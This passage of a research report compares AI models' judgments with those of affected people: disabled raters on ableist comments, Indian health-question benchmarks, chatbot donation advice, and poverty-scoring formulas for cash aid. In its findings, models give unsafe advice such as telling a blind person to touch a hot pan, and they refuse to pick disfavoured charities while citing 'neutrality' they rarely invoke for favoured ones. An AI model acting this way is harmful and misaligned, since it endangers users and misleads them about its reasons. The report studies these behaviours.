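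Agreement with doctors is more useful when patients have already said what they want. Chandak and colleagues' cases state the wishes of the patient or someone who speaks for them, so a model that gave autonomy as much weight as the doctors did would often follow those wishes. But giving autonomy that weight wouldn't help the model guess the priorities of patients nobody has asked.

Doctors are also a better standard for facts than for priorities. An oncologist usually knows better than a patient how often a drug causes a severe rash and how many months of life it is likely to add. Whether those months are worth the rash depends on the patient, and two patients with the same cancer may reasonably decide differently.

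## Evaluations carried out by affected people

Researchers have rarely asked patients or people without housing to judge the same cases as a model. They have asked disabled people more often, usually to rate how harmful an online comment is. These studies didn't ask participants to weigh an insult against a lost job or a building without a ramp, so the ratings cover only a small part of what disabled people might want fixed. They do, however, allow a direct comparison between models and affected people, because both judged the same comments.

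### Harm ratings in the United States and India

In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) had 130 disabled people in the US and 45 in India rate social media comments for toxicity (how hostile a comment is) and ableism (how prejudiced it is against disabled people). Of the 100 comments, 85 were ableist and 15 were harmless ones included as a check. Each comment got three to five ratings. Four models made in the US and four made in India rated the same comments from 0 to 10. All eight are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The table gives the average ratings for the 85 ableist comments.

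| Who rated | Ableism | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people in India | 6.97 | 7.13 |
| Disabled people in the US | 6.47 | 6.55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (US-made) | 9.32 | 8.34 |
| GPT-4o (US-made) | 8.98 | 7.57 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (US-made) | 8.32 | 7.19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (US-made) | 7.61 | 7.06 |
| Nanda (Indian-made) | 7.04 | 6.69 |
| Gajendra (Indian-made) | 6.98 | 4.84 |
| Krutrim 2 (Indian-made) | 6.37 | 5.96 |
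| Airavata (Indian-made) | 4.01 | 3.69 |

The researchers conclude that US-made models overrate harm and Indian-made models underrate it. The US-made models rated the comments as more ableist than either group of people did, but Claude and Llama nearly matched the Indian participants on toxicity. The Indian-made models all rated toxicity lower than the Indian participants did, but the average ableism ratings from Nanda and Gajendra were within 0.1 of the Indian participants' average. Nanda, Gajendra and Airavata are all adapted from Llama, a US-made model, so where a model comes from seems to explain little.

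(The survey form for people ran from 1 to 10. Some averages for US participants are below 1, so the researchers seem to have converted those ratings to the models' scale. If they didn't convert the Indian ratings, the Indian average for ableism should be about 6.6, which would leave the pattern much the same.)

A model's average rating can match people's even when its ratings of individual comments differ. Gajendra rated the 15 harmless comments 3.91 for ableism on average, while Indian participants rated them 2.43. It also endorsed a comment that autism isn't a disability, a view Indian participants rejected.

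Phutane and Vashistha think the US-made models have learned American ideas of harm. The averages don't support this, because all four models are further from the American participants on ableism than from the Indian participants. Individual comments are better evidence for their view.

| Comment | India | US | US-made models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All people with disabilities are defective" | 9.56 | 9.11 | not given |
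| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 8.13 | 0.67 | not given |
| "But you're so young to be on all this medication!" | 3.30 | 7.04 | 6.75 |
| "I attended a charity for your disability once, it was very motivating" | 2.80 | 5.78 | 6.18 |
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 1.63 | 5.28 | not given |

On the comments about medication and charity, the models' judgments were closer to the Americans' than to the other group's. The researchers chose these comments as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. A rank correlation between each model and each group would show that, but the study reports only the correlation between the two groups of people, which was 0.55 for ableism.

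### Praise, pity and intention

The two groups also gave different reasons. American participants distinguished rudeness from ableism, pointing out that anyone might be asked whether their partner loves them. Indian participants thought the question played on a disabled person's fear that a partner stays out of pity.

American participants often found praise condescending, while Indian participants tended to consider what the speaker meant. One Indian participant said that life is harder for disabled people because the world isn't built for them, and "it's nice to get recognition for it." But Indian participants strongly disliked pity, and many wanted to educate the person who had made a hurtful comment. Some also connected ableism with gender, caste and class. When a comment claimed that vegans don't become disabled, one participant noted that diet in India is also a matter of religion and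 caste.

The models' explanations left out these connections. The US-made models instead used terms such as "inspiration porn", which means presenting disabled people's ordinary lives as uplifting for everyone else. Most of the Indian explanations did not include this idea.

Phutane and Vashistha treat the Indian participants' answers as correct when scoring the models, but also describe these participants as "overlooking" the condescension in some comments. If the participants did miss a harm, a model that flags it is right and their ratings are the wrong standard. The claim that they missed it resembles the claim that deprived people have learned to want less, and it needs the same kind of independent evidence. The participant who wanted recognition gave a reason for welcoming the praise, so they hadn't overlooked anything.

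### The same comments in Hindi

The researchers translated all 100 comments into casual and formal Hindi, which use different words for "you". GPT-4o and Gemini rated both versions as less toxic and less ableist than the English. Claude and Llama rated both as less toxic, but only the formal version as less ableist. According to the study's summary, all eight models were more tolerant in Hindi. However, Nanda's ratings showed no significant difference on either measure.

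Indian participants' ratings didn't differ significantly between English and Hindi. This suggests that the translations were about as harmful as the originals, but different kinds of people may have rated each version. The researchers recruited the English raters through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, and the Hindi raters through personal contacts, disability organisations and social media.

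Some translations may also be milder than the English. The US-made models rated "What is wrong with you?" at 8.32 for toxicity in English and 3.17 in Hindi. The Hindi version asks roughly what the person's trouble is, which can sound like concern. Still, if the overall pattern is right, a platform that relied on one of these models might delete a comment in English and leave its Hindi equivalent online.

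People tended to find casual Hindi less toxic than formal Hindi because it sounded like a friend talking. For example, a suggestion to get better glasses seemed supportive in casual Hindi but intrusive in formal Hindi. The evidence for an overall difference is weak, since the test statistic of -1.86 falls just short of the usual significance threshold. Claude, Llama and Krutrim rated the casual comments as more toxic, whereas Gemini and Airavata tended to rate them as less toxic, as people did.

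Telling the models that the reader was a disabled person in India, and asking them to consider the country's people, made little difference. This prompt is weaker than full persona prompting, because the models answered as a moderation system rather than as a disabled Indian. Only Nanda's ableism ratings changed significantly, falling from an average of 7.04 to 6.71. The researchers find it alarming that mentioning India made a model more tolerant, but the change only moved Nanda from slightly above the Indian participants' average of 6.97 to slightly below it. One of the comments Nanda rated lower asked whether someone had tried a common painkiller, and Indian participants often saw unsolicited health advice as well meant.

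*Beyond Keywords* (2025) had models label comments about autism from the perspectives of autistic people, non-autistic people, and people with varying levels of acceptance. The models reproduced the labels of biased people more accurately than those of autistic people.

### Disabled and non-disabled raters

*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024), an earlier study, shows how much the choice of reference group can matter. Its ratings of 200 comments, including the 100 used in the later study, came from 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans. Both studies report recruiting 130 disabled Americans through Prolific, so these are probably the same people, and the American results shouldn't count as two independent findings.

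| Who rated | Toxicity of ableist comments |
|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 |

Claude and GPT-4 look too lenient compared with disabled people, but slightly strict compared with non-disabled people. A test that used the general public as its standard would have missed this leniency or even suggested that the models were too strict. Non-disabled people can apparently overestimate how bad life with a disability is and still underestimate how much an insult hurts.

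The largest gaps involved comments that sound friendly. Disabled people rated "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" at 9.67 for toxicity, but GPT-4 rated it at 3.80.

Gemini had the lowest average score, but its ordering of the ableist comments was the closest to disabled people's, with a correlation of 0.51. GPT-4's was the furthest, at 0.36. If a model is consistently too lenient, a platform can compensate by lowering the score at which it removes comments. This doesn't fix a wrong order, because the lower threshold would also remove comments that disabled people don't mind.

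A model can also go from too lenient to too strict between versions. In the earlier study, Gemini Flash gave ableist comments an average ableism rating of 5.49, well below disabled people's 7.15. In the later one, Gemini 2.0 Flash's average was 9.32, well above either group's average. The choice of comments can't explain the rise, since American participants' average was lower for the later set.

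### Explaining and correcting ableism

Phutane and colleagues also asked 40 other disabled people to judge the models' explanations of why comments were ableist. Participants appreciated that the models recognized common insults, but found the explanations generic, clinical and judgmental. According to GPT-4, telling someone with dyscalculia (difficulty with numbers) that they would fail in science discourages them and reinforces stereotypes. A disabled person explaining the same comment also said that support can remove barriers and that plenty of people with dyscalculia succeed in science.

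A later study, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), seems to contradict this. The researchers had GPT-4o write seven short stories, each about someone with a different kind of disability, and asked 110 disabled people to mark ableist sentences, explain the problem and suggest a correction. They combined points that at least two people had made into one human version per story, and had GPT-4o produce its own. More than 100 other disabled people then compared the two versions without knowing that one came from people.

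On average, participants agreed with 72.3% of the points in each version. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI version, 23.4% preferred the human one and 32.7% had no preference. Participants liked the AI version's plain language and consistency, though some found it cold, and one complained that it had removed a mention of a character's deafness.

The human version was at a disadvantage. Smith and colleagues had told the contributors to keep explanations under 300 characters, sound as objective as a spell checker and leave out personal examples. Participants in the earlier study had wanted warmth and personal experience, which these rules discouraged. GPT-4o also wrote the first drafts of the combined explanations and corrections, which the researchers then edited. So participants compared a model's writing with text assembled from several people's remarks, not one disabled writer's work.

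The preference for the AI version is better evidence about its editing than about its judgment of harm. Participants rated the human version slightly better at identifying ableist phrases in six of the seven stories, and the AI version better at correcting them in six of the seven. Neither difference was statistically significant overall.

### Disagreement among affected people

Members of an affected group often disagree about what is harmful, which is a difficulty for all these studies. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) collected 525 replies from three models to questions and requests about disability. Four people with experience of disability labelled the replies as harmful or safe, two people to each reply. The two disagreed about 27.2% of the replies, most often those that touched on human rights or a disabled person's identity.

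Much of the agreement on the other 72.8% could be chance. The raters called about 26% of replies harmful, and two people who each picked that share at random would agree 61% of the time (0.26² + 0.74²). Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement. Here that is (0.73 - 0.61) / (1 - 0.61), or about 0.3, and the published average is 0.31. For replies meant to test for pity, kappa was only 0.09.

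Members of other groups disagree with each other at least as much. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis et al., 2026) studied slurs that some members of the targeted group have reclaimed as a sign of solidarity. LGBTQIA+, Black and women annotators answered questions about 100 posts for each of three slurs, including whether they would report the post as hate speech. The table shows agreement within groups. The measures differ slightly, but in each one 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

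| Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Four disabled people | Whether a model's reply is harmful | 0.31 |
| 15 to 18 disabled people per story | Which sentences are ableist | 0.18 to 0.40 |
| 21 members of groups targeted by slurs | How a post uses the slur and whether to report it | 0.06 to 0.21 |

Some of the disagreement comes from missing context, since a reclaimed slur can look like an attack if nobody knows who wrote it. Chance and colleagues found that ratings from Perspective, Google's automated tool for detecting abuse, matched annotators' judgments poorly. For two of the three slurs studied, the ratings matched better when annotators assumed the author was an outsider. Using the tool may therefore silence people who use these words among themselves.

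Researchers can increase agreement among raters by training them, but the training may teach them which answers to give. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes a dataset of comments about autism. Its annotators received an orientation and a glossary based on autistic people's views. Autistic people disagree about what is ableist, so a glossary has to favour some of their views over others. Chance and colleagues did not train their annotators.

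*StereoTales* (2026) found a correlation of 0.62 between 23 models' ratings of how harmful 1,580 stereotypes are and a human panel's average ratings. Averaging the panel's ratings hides any disagreement between the people a stereotype is about and everyone else.

Low agreement also makes small panels unreliable. If two people's ratings correlate at r, the averages of two panels of n people from the same group should correlate at about nr / (1 + (n - 1)r). With r = 0.3, that gives 0.56 for panels of three, 0.68 for panels of five and about 0.8 for panels of nine. Indian and American participants' ratings correlated at 0.55, with three to five ratings per comment, which is not much lower than two panels from the same country might produce. The correlation alone is therefore weak evidence of a cultural difference, though some of the difference is probably real, because gaps as wide as the one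 between 8.13 and 0.67 came with plausible explanations.

### Who chooses what to test

Affected people can help decide what an evaluation looks for, as well as score answers. Workshops with more than 100 disabled people helped Kim and colleagues decide which harms to look for. Disabled contributors could also veto any category that didn't seem meaningful to them.

As a result, the test could find harms other than the slurs, threats and dangerous instructions that standard safety tests mostly look for. The final list of 12 harms included pity, encouragement to hide a disability, and replies too long or disorganized for someone who has trouble processing text. Ordinary questions with no hostile intent produced harmful replies 13.9% of the time. In one case, a model told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done.

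When the two disabled raters disagreed about a reply, though, a fifth person decided whether it was harmful. The study describes this person as an expert in testing AI systems for failures and doesn't mention experience of disability. The expert judged 57 of the 143 disputed replies harmful, which raised the overall rate of harm from 17.5% to 23.6%.

### Samiksha, step by step

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes Samiksha, a test of health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The team developed it in India between June and August 2025.

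The researchers first interviewed five civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which had already deployed chatbots. The organisations described what people ask and what a good answer looks like. The researchers used these descriptions to define eight topics, such as maternal health and care for older people, plus a category for everything else.

Fifteen paid workers, five for each language, wrote 810 questions they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. In one of the sample questions the researchers gave them, a patient whose gynaecologist tells her mother everything wants to change doctors without causing awkwardness. The workers' own questions were also tied to family life. One asked what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed a baby immediately but the hospital prevents it. Another asked whether wearing jeans at night makes women less likely to have children.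 Standard medical tests for AI often use multiple-choice questions from professional exams, which have one correct answer and no family context.

Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, scored the answers of three models: Sarvam-M, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 405B. They judged clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and said which of two answers they preferred. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M were also used to score the same answers, because developers often use models as a cheap substitute for human judges.

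The two model judges gave nearly every answer from the three models close to full marks. Their scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with people's. On helpfulness, each judge's scores had a correlation below 0.1 with people's. People preferred Qwen3's answers overall, while GPT-4o rated Sarvam-M's highest. A developer who used GPT-4o as the judge would therefore not have chosen the model these speakers liked best.

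Hamna and colleagues say that people noticed missing information, subtle errors and awkward language that the model judges overlooked. That is plausible, but noise probably explains part of the low correlation. The analysis compares people with models but doesn't compare workers with each other, so it doesn't show how much of the variation in people's scores reflects real differences in quality. Workers also said they found accuracy hard to judge. The researchers now recommend a separate check by medical experts.

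### What participants asked for and what the test kept

The organisations said a chatbot should ask for missing details before it answers and take account of the user's family and social situation. The researchers reduced this advice to four criteria that could apply to a health chatbot anywhere, and the final scoring system doesn't measure everything the organisations wanted. Samiksha also allows only one question and one answer, so a model that asked for more details might well have scored badly on completeness.

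The organisations also disagreed with each other. One favoured reassuring answers, even if slightly too optimistic, as long as they sent the user to a clinic. Another wanted complete facts with references. Users' preferences differed too, in ways a single helpfulness score can't reflect. The organisations that had evaluated chatbots reported that community health workers liked short answers, whereas patients and carers liked longer, more comforting ones.

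Samiksha also provides little evidence about which health problems matter most. Workers wrote roughly the same number of questions on each topic, so a rare worry counts as much as a common one. The team had real questions from chatbot logs, which might have shown what people ask about most, but left them out because many made no sense outside the original conversation. The invented questions tended to be less urgent than the real ones. Some also echoed the researchers' examples. After reading a sample question about snakebite, several workers wrote questions about rat bites.

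### Two standard tests

*Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, September 2026) audited SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions, and 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers.

SimpleQA has 362 questions about the Global South, or 8.4% of the test, but 117 of them are about when Colombian towns were founded. One contributor wrote all 117, which make up one in every 37 questions in the test. Without the questions about Colombia, the Global South's share falls to 5.4%. In the Arena sample, 76.3% of conversations were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian had one conversation each.

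The rest of the audit is less convincing than these counts. Zahra and colleagues also scored each SimpleQA question on six criteria for cultural narrowness, and the questions averaged 1.78 out of 12, where higher is worse. They then wrote 50 new questions about subjects such as oral traditions and community knowledge, which averaged 0.64. But one criterion, reliance on English-language written sources, accounts for 1.00 of the 1.14-point gap, because every SimpleQA question scored 1 on it and every new question scored 0. On two other criteria, the human raters agreed less often than they would have by chance, even after discussing their disagreements.

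The audit also included no input from people in Colombia or anywhere else on what they would want a model to know. Its criteria come from academic work on evaluation, so it can show whom a test leaves out but not what those people would add to it.

One person's interests could have shaped Samiksha more than one contributor's interest in Colombian towns shaped SimpleQA, because only 15 people wrote Samiksha's 810 questions, an average of 54 each. Assigning topics in advance reduced this risk.

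### Who takes part

These evaluations often leave out the affected people who have the least in common with AI developers. Samiksha's question writers were aged 19 to 36, so its questions about old age came from younger relatives. All the writers used chatbots regularly, and all but one were undergraduates or graduates. Smith and colleagues required participants to have a degree and some training in diversity or disability. Kim and colleagues recruited workshop participants through a network of disabled employees, and Chance and colleagues recruited through groups for AI researchers.

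People with diversity training have probably learned to recognize praise as a form of ableism, so disabled Americans without that training may give ratings closer to the Indian participants' than these studies suggest. Online recruitment also misses disabled people who can't easily use a survey website, and poor people without internet access. The American ratings show that the sampled groups can still differ from the general public in useful ways, but these groups don't represent everyone who shares their disability or illness.

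How much a small sample matters depends on what researchers want to learn. One blind person is enough to show that a safety test should include cooking advice, because the danger is obvious once someone points it out. A small sample can also show that a health chatbot will get questions about a mother-in-law. But 45 people can't establish how disabled Indians as a whole rank harms, and 15 young chatbot users can't establish which health problems worry Indians most.

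Small groups of affected people are therefore better at deciding what a test should cover than at setting the correct answers. For contested harms, researchers could publish the distribution of people's ratings and check whether a model can predict it, including minority views. A model that learned only the average would treat "It's amazing how positive you are!" as mildly offensive to everyone, even though some disabled people find it insulting and others are glad to hear it.

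## Donation advice and poverty scoring in use

AI systems already affect who gets help. Donors ask chatbots where to give, and governments use computer-generated poverty scores to choose which families get cash. The chatbots are language models, but most of the scores come from older statistical methods that predict how much a household consumes.

### Where chatbots would give

In May 2026, ten set-ups of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, answered a question about where they would donate money if they had some. Eight of the ten put effective global health charities first. Five brought up the principles of effective altruism unprompted, a movement that uses evidence to look for ways to do the most good. Six listed reducing catastrophic risks from AI among their causes, and three listed animal welfare.

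The answers depend on the wording and on the version of the chatbot. A donor who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities asked the free versions of three chatbots what they would do with the money. Claude still reasoned much like an effective altruist, ChatGPT drew on the movement's ideas only in passing, and Gemini didn't draw on them at all. In another trial, a parent told Gemini that their child's accident had made them want to help other families, and the reply contained nothing typical of effective altruism. But questions about Jewish and Muslim giving still brought up the kind of charities GiveWell recommends, alongside traditional ones.

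These trials were informal, with only a few answers to each question. One possible explanation for the pattern is that, while most donors start from a cause or a place, people who write about where to give without doing so are often effective altruists. A question that names no cause would then draw on their writing.

Naming a place in a question about giving can change a chatbot's advice a lot. In January 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok answered six plain questions about giving, and their answers were scored from 1 to 5 for how well they matched charity evaluators' evidence-based recommendations. The average score was 4.3 when the question was about the best charities in the world, but 2.2 when it was about the best non-profits in Africa. For the Africa question, all three chatbots gave long lists of large organisations, apparently chosen for their size. The scores come from one quick, subjective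 assessment and don't measure whether Africans would agree with the advice.

Putting global health first seems to fit what aid recipients want, since health came first in Afrobarometer's survey and many of IDinsight's respondents refused to trade a child's life for cash. Recipients' own answers may explain some of this agreement, because chatbots often cite GiveWell, whose weights partly reflect IDinsight's survey.

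But a chatbot that puts global health first could value a life at 20 cash transfers or at 2,000, so its answer doesn't show whether it would make the same trade-offs as recipients. Recipients also weren't asked in these trials where they would send the money. Six of the ten set-ups listed the risk of an AI catastrophe, which isn't among the problems that Afrobarometer's respondents named most often.

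### Whether advice follows a model's own ranking

A model that consistently ranks some charities above others may steer donors towards them. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They used five models and 72 possible donation recipients, which they do not name.

The researchers asked each model which of two recipients has the more positive impact on the world, and repeated this for all 2,556 pairs to rank the recipients. In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two recipients to donate to. For every model, the correlation between the impact ranking and the ranking by donation advice was between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlation between the impact ranking and the amounts the model suggested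 was 0.80 to 0.91.

The high correlation isn't surprising because the questions are so similar, although the researchers describe it as preferences predicting behaviour. Anyone who thinks a charity does the most good will probably recommend it. The researchers also asked the model to give more of the $100,000 to "more useful" recipients, which is close to asking for the first ranking again. The results are better evidence that the models' advice is consistent than that the models have hidden aims. Consistency still matters because if a model's ranking undervalues something recipients care about, the error will affect many donations in the same direction.

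The models also more often refused to choose when the recipients ranked low. In three of the models, the reasons for refusing differed by rank. For recipients in the top quarter of the ranking, 96% to 99% of refusals described giving as a personal decision. For those in the bottom quarter, 51% to 61% did, and 27% to 30% cited the need to stay neutral. A donor told that a model must stay neutral wouldn't guess that it rarely gives this reason for charities it ranks highly.

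The models' rankings had little effect on how well they did other work. When users promised to donate a prize if the model answered a reading question correctly, the largest difference in accuracy between favoured and unfavoured recipients was less than one percentage point. On harder tasks that required software tools, Slama and colleagues found no clear effect, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

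The study doesn't name the recipients, so it can't show which causes gain from the models' advice or whether aid recipients would agree with that advice.

### How belongings become a poverty score

Governments that give cash to poor families have to decide which families are poor. In low-income countries, most people work informally and have no payslips to check, so many governments use a proxy means test, which estimates a household's consumption from things that are easier to see.

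Statisticians first survey a sample of households, recording how much each one consumes and visible facts such as roof type, motorcycle ownership and number of children. They then find the weights that best predict consumption from the visible facts. Officials collect only those facts from everyone else, and the households with the lowest predicted consumption get the money.

Suppose a formula starts at $2.00 per person a day, adds $0.50 for brick walls and $0.60 for a motorcycle, and subtracts $0.20 for each child. Family A has brick walls, three children and no motorcycle, so its score is 2.00 + 0.50 - 0.60 = $1.90. Family B has wooden walls, one child and no motorcycle, so its score is $1.80, and it comes first. If family A's only earner fell ill last month and the family now lives on $1.00 per person a day, its score is still $1.90, because nothing the formula counts has changed.

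Social registries are the databases that usually support such tests. According to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), the number of countries with social registries rose from 23 in 2013 to 60 in 2022. The World Bank has financed many of these registries.

### Asset scores and villagers' rankings in Indonesia

Indonesia's cash programme of 2005–2006 chose families using both neighbourhood leaders' suggestions and asset scores. It aimed to reach the poorest third of households, but the World Bank estimated that it missed 47% of them and that 45% of the money went to families who weren't poor. More than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because people were so unhappy with the lists.

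In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) worked with the government to test an alternative in 640 neighbourhoods, each randomly assigned one of three methods. In one group, officials calculated an asset score from 49 facts about each household. In another, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. A facilitator held up cards with two families' names, asked which was better off, and hung the cards in order along a string, then added the other families one at a time. The third group combined the two methods. The poorest households on each list received about $3, slightly more than a day's wage.

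The asset score did slightly better than the villagers when judged by consumption, misclassifying 30% of households as poor or not poor, compared with about 33% for the villagers. The villagers did better when judged by what people themselves said. The table gives each list's average rank correlation, calculated from the published estimates, with four measures of how well off households are.

| Compared with | Asset score | Villagers' ranking |
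|---|---|---|
| Households' consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Rankings that neighbours gave in private | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| The neighbourhood head's ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Where households placed themselves on a six-step ladder | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The correlation with neighbours' private rankings is high partly because the same neighbours could attend the meeting. The ladder is a fairer test of whether a method agrees with affected people. The villagers' ranking still did better on it, though a correlation of 0.45 leaves a lot of disagreement. The ladder also measures only people's sense of their own poverty and doesn't show what help they wanted.

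Local leaders and their families were less likely to get money when villagers decided, so leaders favouring their relatives doesn't explain why the villagers' ranking differed from the asset score. A lack of information among villagers doesn't seem to be the main reason either, since neighbours' private rankings contained information about consumption that the asset data missed.

Alatas and colleagues think villagers mean something different by poverty than low consumption per person. Among families with the same consumption per person, villagers at the meetings ranked widows about 11 percentage points poorer, while the asset score did not clearly separate widows from others. The villagers also ranked families with well-connected relatives as richer, perhaps because such families can get help in a bad month. They were considering a family's future risks as well as its current resources.

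Villagers ranked families that spent more on tobacco and alcohol as slightly poorer than others with the same level of consumption, so they didn't penalize smoking and drinking either. In Lukk's experiment, language models gave much less to claimants whose need came from causes such as drinking. The tasks differed, since the villagers ranked wealth and the models divided money, but the villagers knew that the poorest families on their list would be paid.

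Residents made about 60% fewer complaints when villagers chose the recipients, and 94% of neighbourhood heads considered the method appropriate, compared with 57% for the asset score. This doesn't prove that the villagers' list was better, because residents were just as satisfied where it resembled the one an asset score would have produced. They may have valued the local process for its own sake. The payment was also small and made only once, and monthly payments would give people more reason to argue over the ranking or try to manipulate it.

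### Phone records in Togo and Bangladesh

When Covid-19 reached Togo in 2020, the government had no register of poor households and no time to survey everyone. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how the government used phone records instead. It first chose the 100 poorest of 397 small districts, using wealth estimates from satellite images. The researchers then surveyed a sample of phone users and trained a machine-learning program to predict poverty from their phone use. The program estimated the poverty of other subscribers, and those it rated poorest qualified for payments to their phones.

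The method missed 53% of the people it was meant to reach, the poorest 29% in those districts. Choosing at random would have missed about 70%, and paying people according to the wealth of their area would have missed 61% to 67%. When the model or phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments reaching the right people fell by 10% to 14%.

These figures measure how closely one estimate of poverty agrees with another. The researchers couldn't measure consumption by phone, so they counted people as poor if they scored low on a proxy means test, which explained only about 48% of the variation in consumption. They didn't ask Togolese people which of their neighbours needed the money most.

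Many people never got as far as being scored. An earlier survey had found that 71% of rural men owned a phone but only 33% of rural women did. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of all those who tried succeeded, after an average of four attempts. An experiment with invented claimants can't reveal this problem, because every claimant in it has already applied. The researchers found that the score didn't wrongly exclude women more often than men, but that finding is limited because they tested only households with phone records.

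A later study in Bangladesh compared phone records with both asset scores and villagers' rankings. The charity GiveDirectly used phone records to choose 22,000 recipients of about $300 each in Cox's Bazar, starting in January 2024. Blumenstock, Aiken and colleagues, in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, found that asset scores were best at identifying the households with the lowest consumption, followed by phone records and then villagers' rankings. Phone records found 32% of the poorest 21% of households and asset scores found 50%. (One of the researchers' slides labels these two figures the other way round, but the matching figures for Togo show which is which.)

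GiveDirectly says phone targeting matched survey-based methods, which is more favourable than the researchers' results. Scoring an extra household from phone records costs almost nothing, compared with $1.25 for an asset survey and $2.33 for a village ranking. But these savings do little good if too much of the aid goes to the wrong families. With $5 million for 100,000 households, the researchers estimate that asset scores would have done more good, even after paying for the surveys. In Togo, where a survey would have cost more and phone records were more accurate, they estimate that phone records were the better choice.

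As in Indonesia, villagers gave priority to widows and widowers, and residents were more satisfied with the villagers' rankings and considered them fairer. Blumenstock and colleagues count only consumption when they estimate how much good each method does. By that measure, choosing a widow over a slightly poorer couple is an error, even if both households' neighbours agree with the choice.

### Applicants' complaints in Jordan

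Jordan's Takaful programme, supported by the World Bank, pays families 40 to 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month. The National Aid Fund, which runs the programme, first checks that applicants meet basic conditions, such as being below the official poverty line. It then ranks the remaining families using a formula with 57 indicators, because there isn't enough money for all of them. About 120,000 households received regular payments in 2022.

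Human Rights Watch interviewed applicants about their experience with the system. One of them, Abdelhameed, a father of two, earned 250 dinars a month in a coffee shop. He paid 140 dinars in rent and 320 for bills and other living costs, and relatives abroad sometimes covered the difference. He could submit his application only after lowering the expenses he reported to match his income, which removed the clearest sign that he needed help.

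Mariam, who lives in one of the country's poorest villages, received payments in 2021 but lost them in 2022. "The car destroyed us," she said. Her family used it to fetch water and sometimes couldn't afford the fuel. Owning a car is a reasonable sign of wealth across a whole country, but a much worse one in a village where people need a car to get water. Indonesia's asset scores allowed for some local differences by using a separate formula for each district.

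The National Aid Fund replied that it lets applicants declare expenses up to about 20% above their income. It set the limit because many people had reported high expenses and no income. It also said that none of the 57 indicators would exclude a family by itself, but acknowledged that owning a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars automatically disqualifies a family. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes, and said the Bank was helping the Fund refine the formula.

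The interviews reveal problems that the formula's designers might not have thought to test for, but not how common those problems are. Human Rights Watch spoke to 36 people or families who had applied for Takaful and nine others who had applied for some kind of support. The organization also generally opposes ranking families by poverty, so it had reason to look for failures.

It is also hard to tell why a particular family missed out. The formula may have given too much weight to the family's car, or a government database may have held the wrong information. The cause may also be that the formula counts only Jordanian members of a household, so a Jordanian woman whose husband and children aren't citizens appears to have a much smaller family than she does. Or the formula may have ranked the family correctly and the money ran out. Each cause needs a different remedy, but outsiders can't work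 out which one applies because the agency won't publish the weights. Alatas and colleagues could link their results to the method of selection because they had assigned the methods at random, which governments seldom do.

Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to replace the ranking with benefits for everyone in broad groups, such as children, disabled people and older people. This would avoid most of the errors, and it might also satisfy people who object to being ranked at all, as some unhoused participants in Kuo and colleagues' study did. Human Rights Watch cites an estimate that modest benefits of this kind would cost less than 1% of Jordan's national income in the first year and slightly more than 2% by 2035.

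The disagreement is largely about whether the budget can grow. Aiken and colleagues calculated that, with a fixed $4 million for rural Togo, any of the selection methods they compared could do more good than an equal payment to everyone, provided the number of recipients was well chosen. The equal payment would have been very small. This argument against universal benefits is much weaker if a government can raise more money, as Human Rights Watch believes Jordan could.

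### Few outside checks

Independent auditors with access to a formula and its data could separate some of these causes, but such audits are rare. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over ten years, although Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms. Eticas, the organisation behind the paper, carries out audits and would benefit from more demand for them, but others can check the count because the paper lists the cases.

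Eticas audited a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children to predict which of them were at risk. The system used 280 facts from school and other government records, and often scored children unlike any in the data used to build it. The auditors found that it mostly detected poverty. A high poverty score brings a family money in a cash programme, but in this system it could mark the family's children as being in danger. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but it has never been published in full.

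## Attempts to bring models closer to affected people's priorities

Researchers have tried to reduce these mismatches by telling a model what a person wants, training it on survey answers, and deriving an allocation rule from people's choices. These methods can change what a system recommends. But most of the experiments didn't include affected people, so it is harder to establish whether the changes bring the system closer to their priorities.

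### Telling a model what the patient wants

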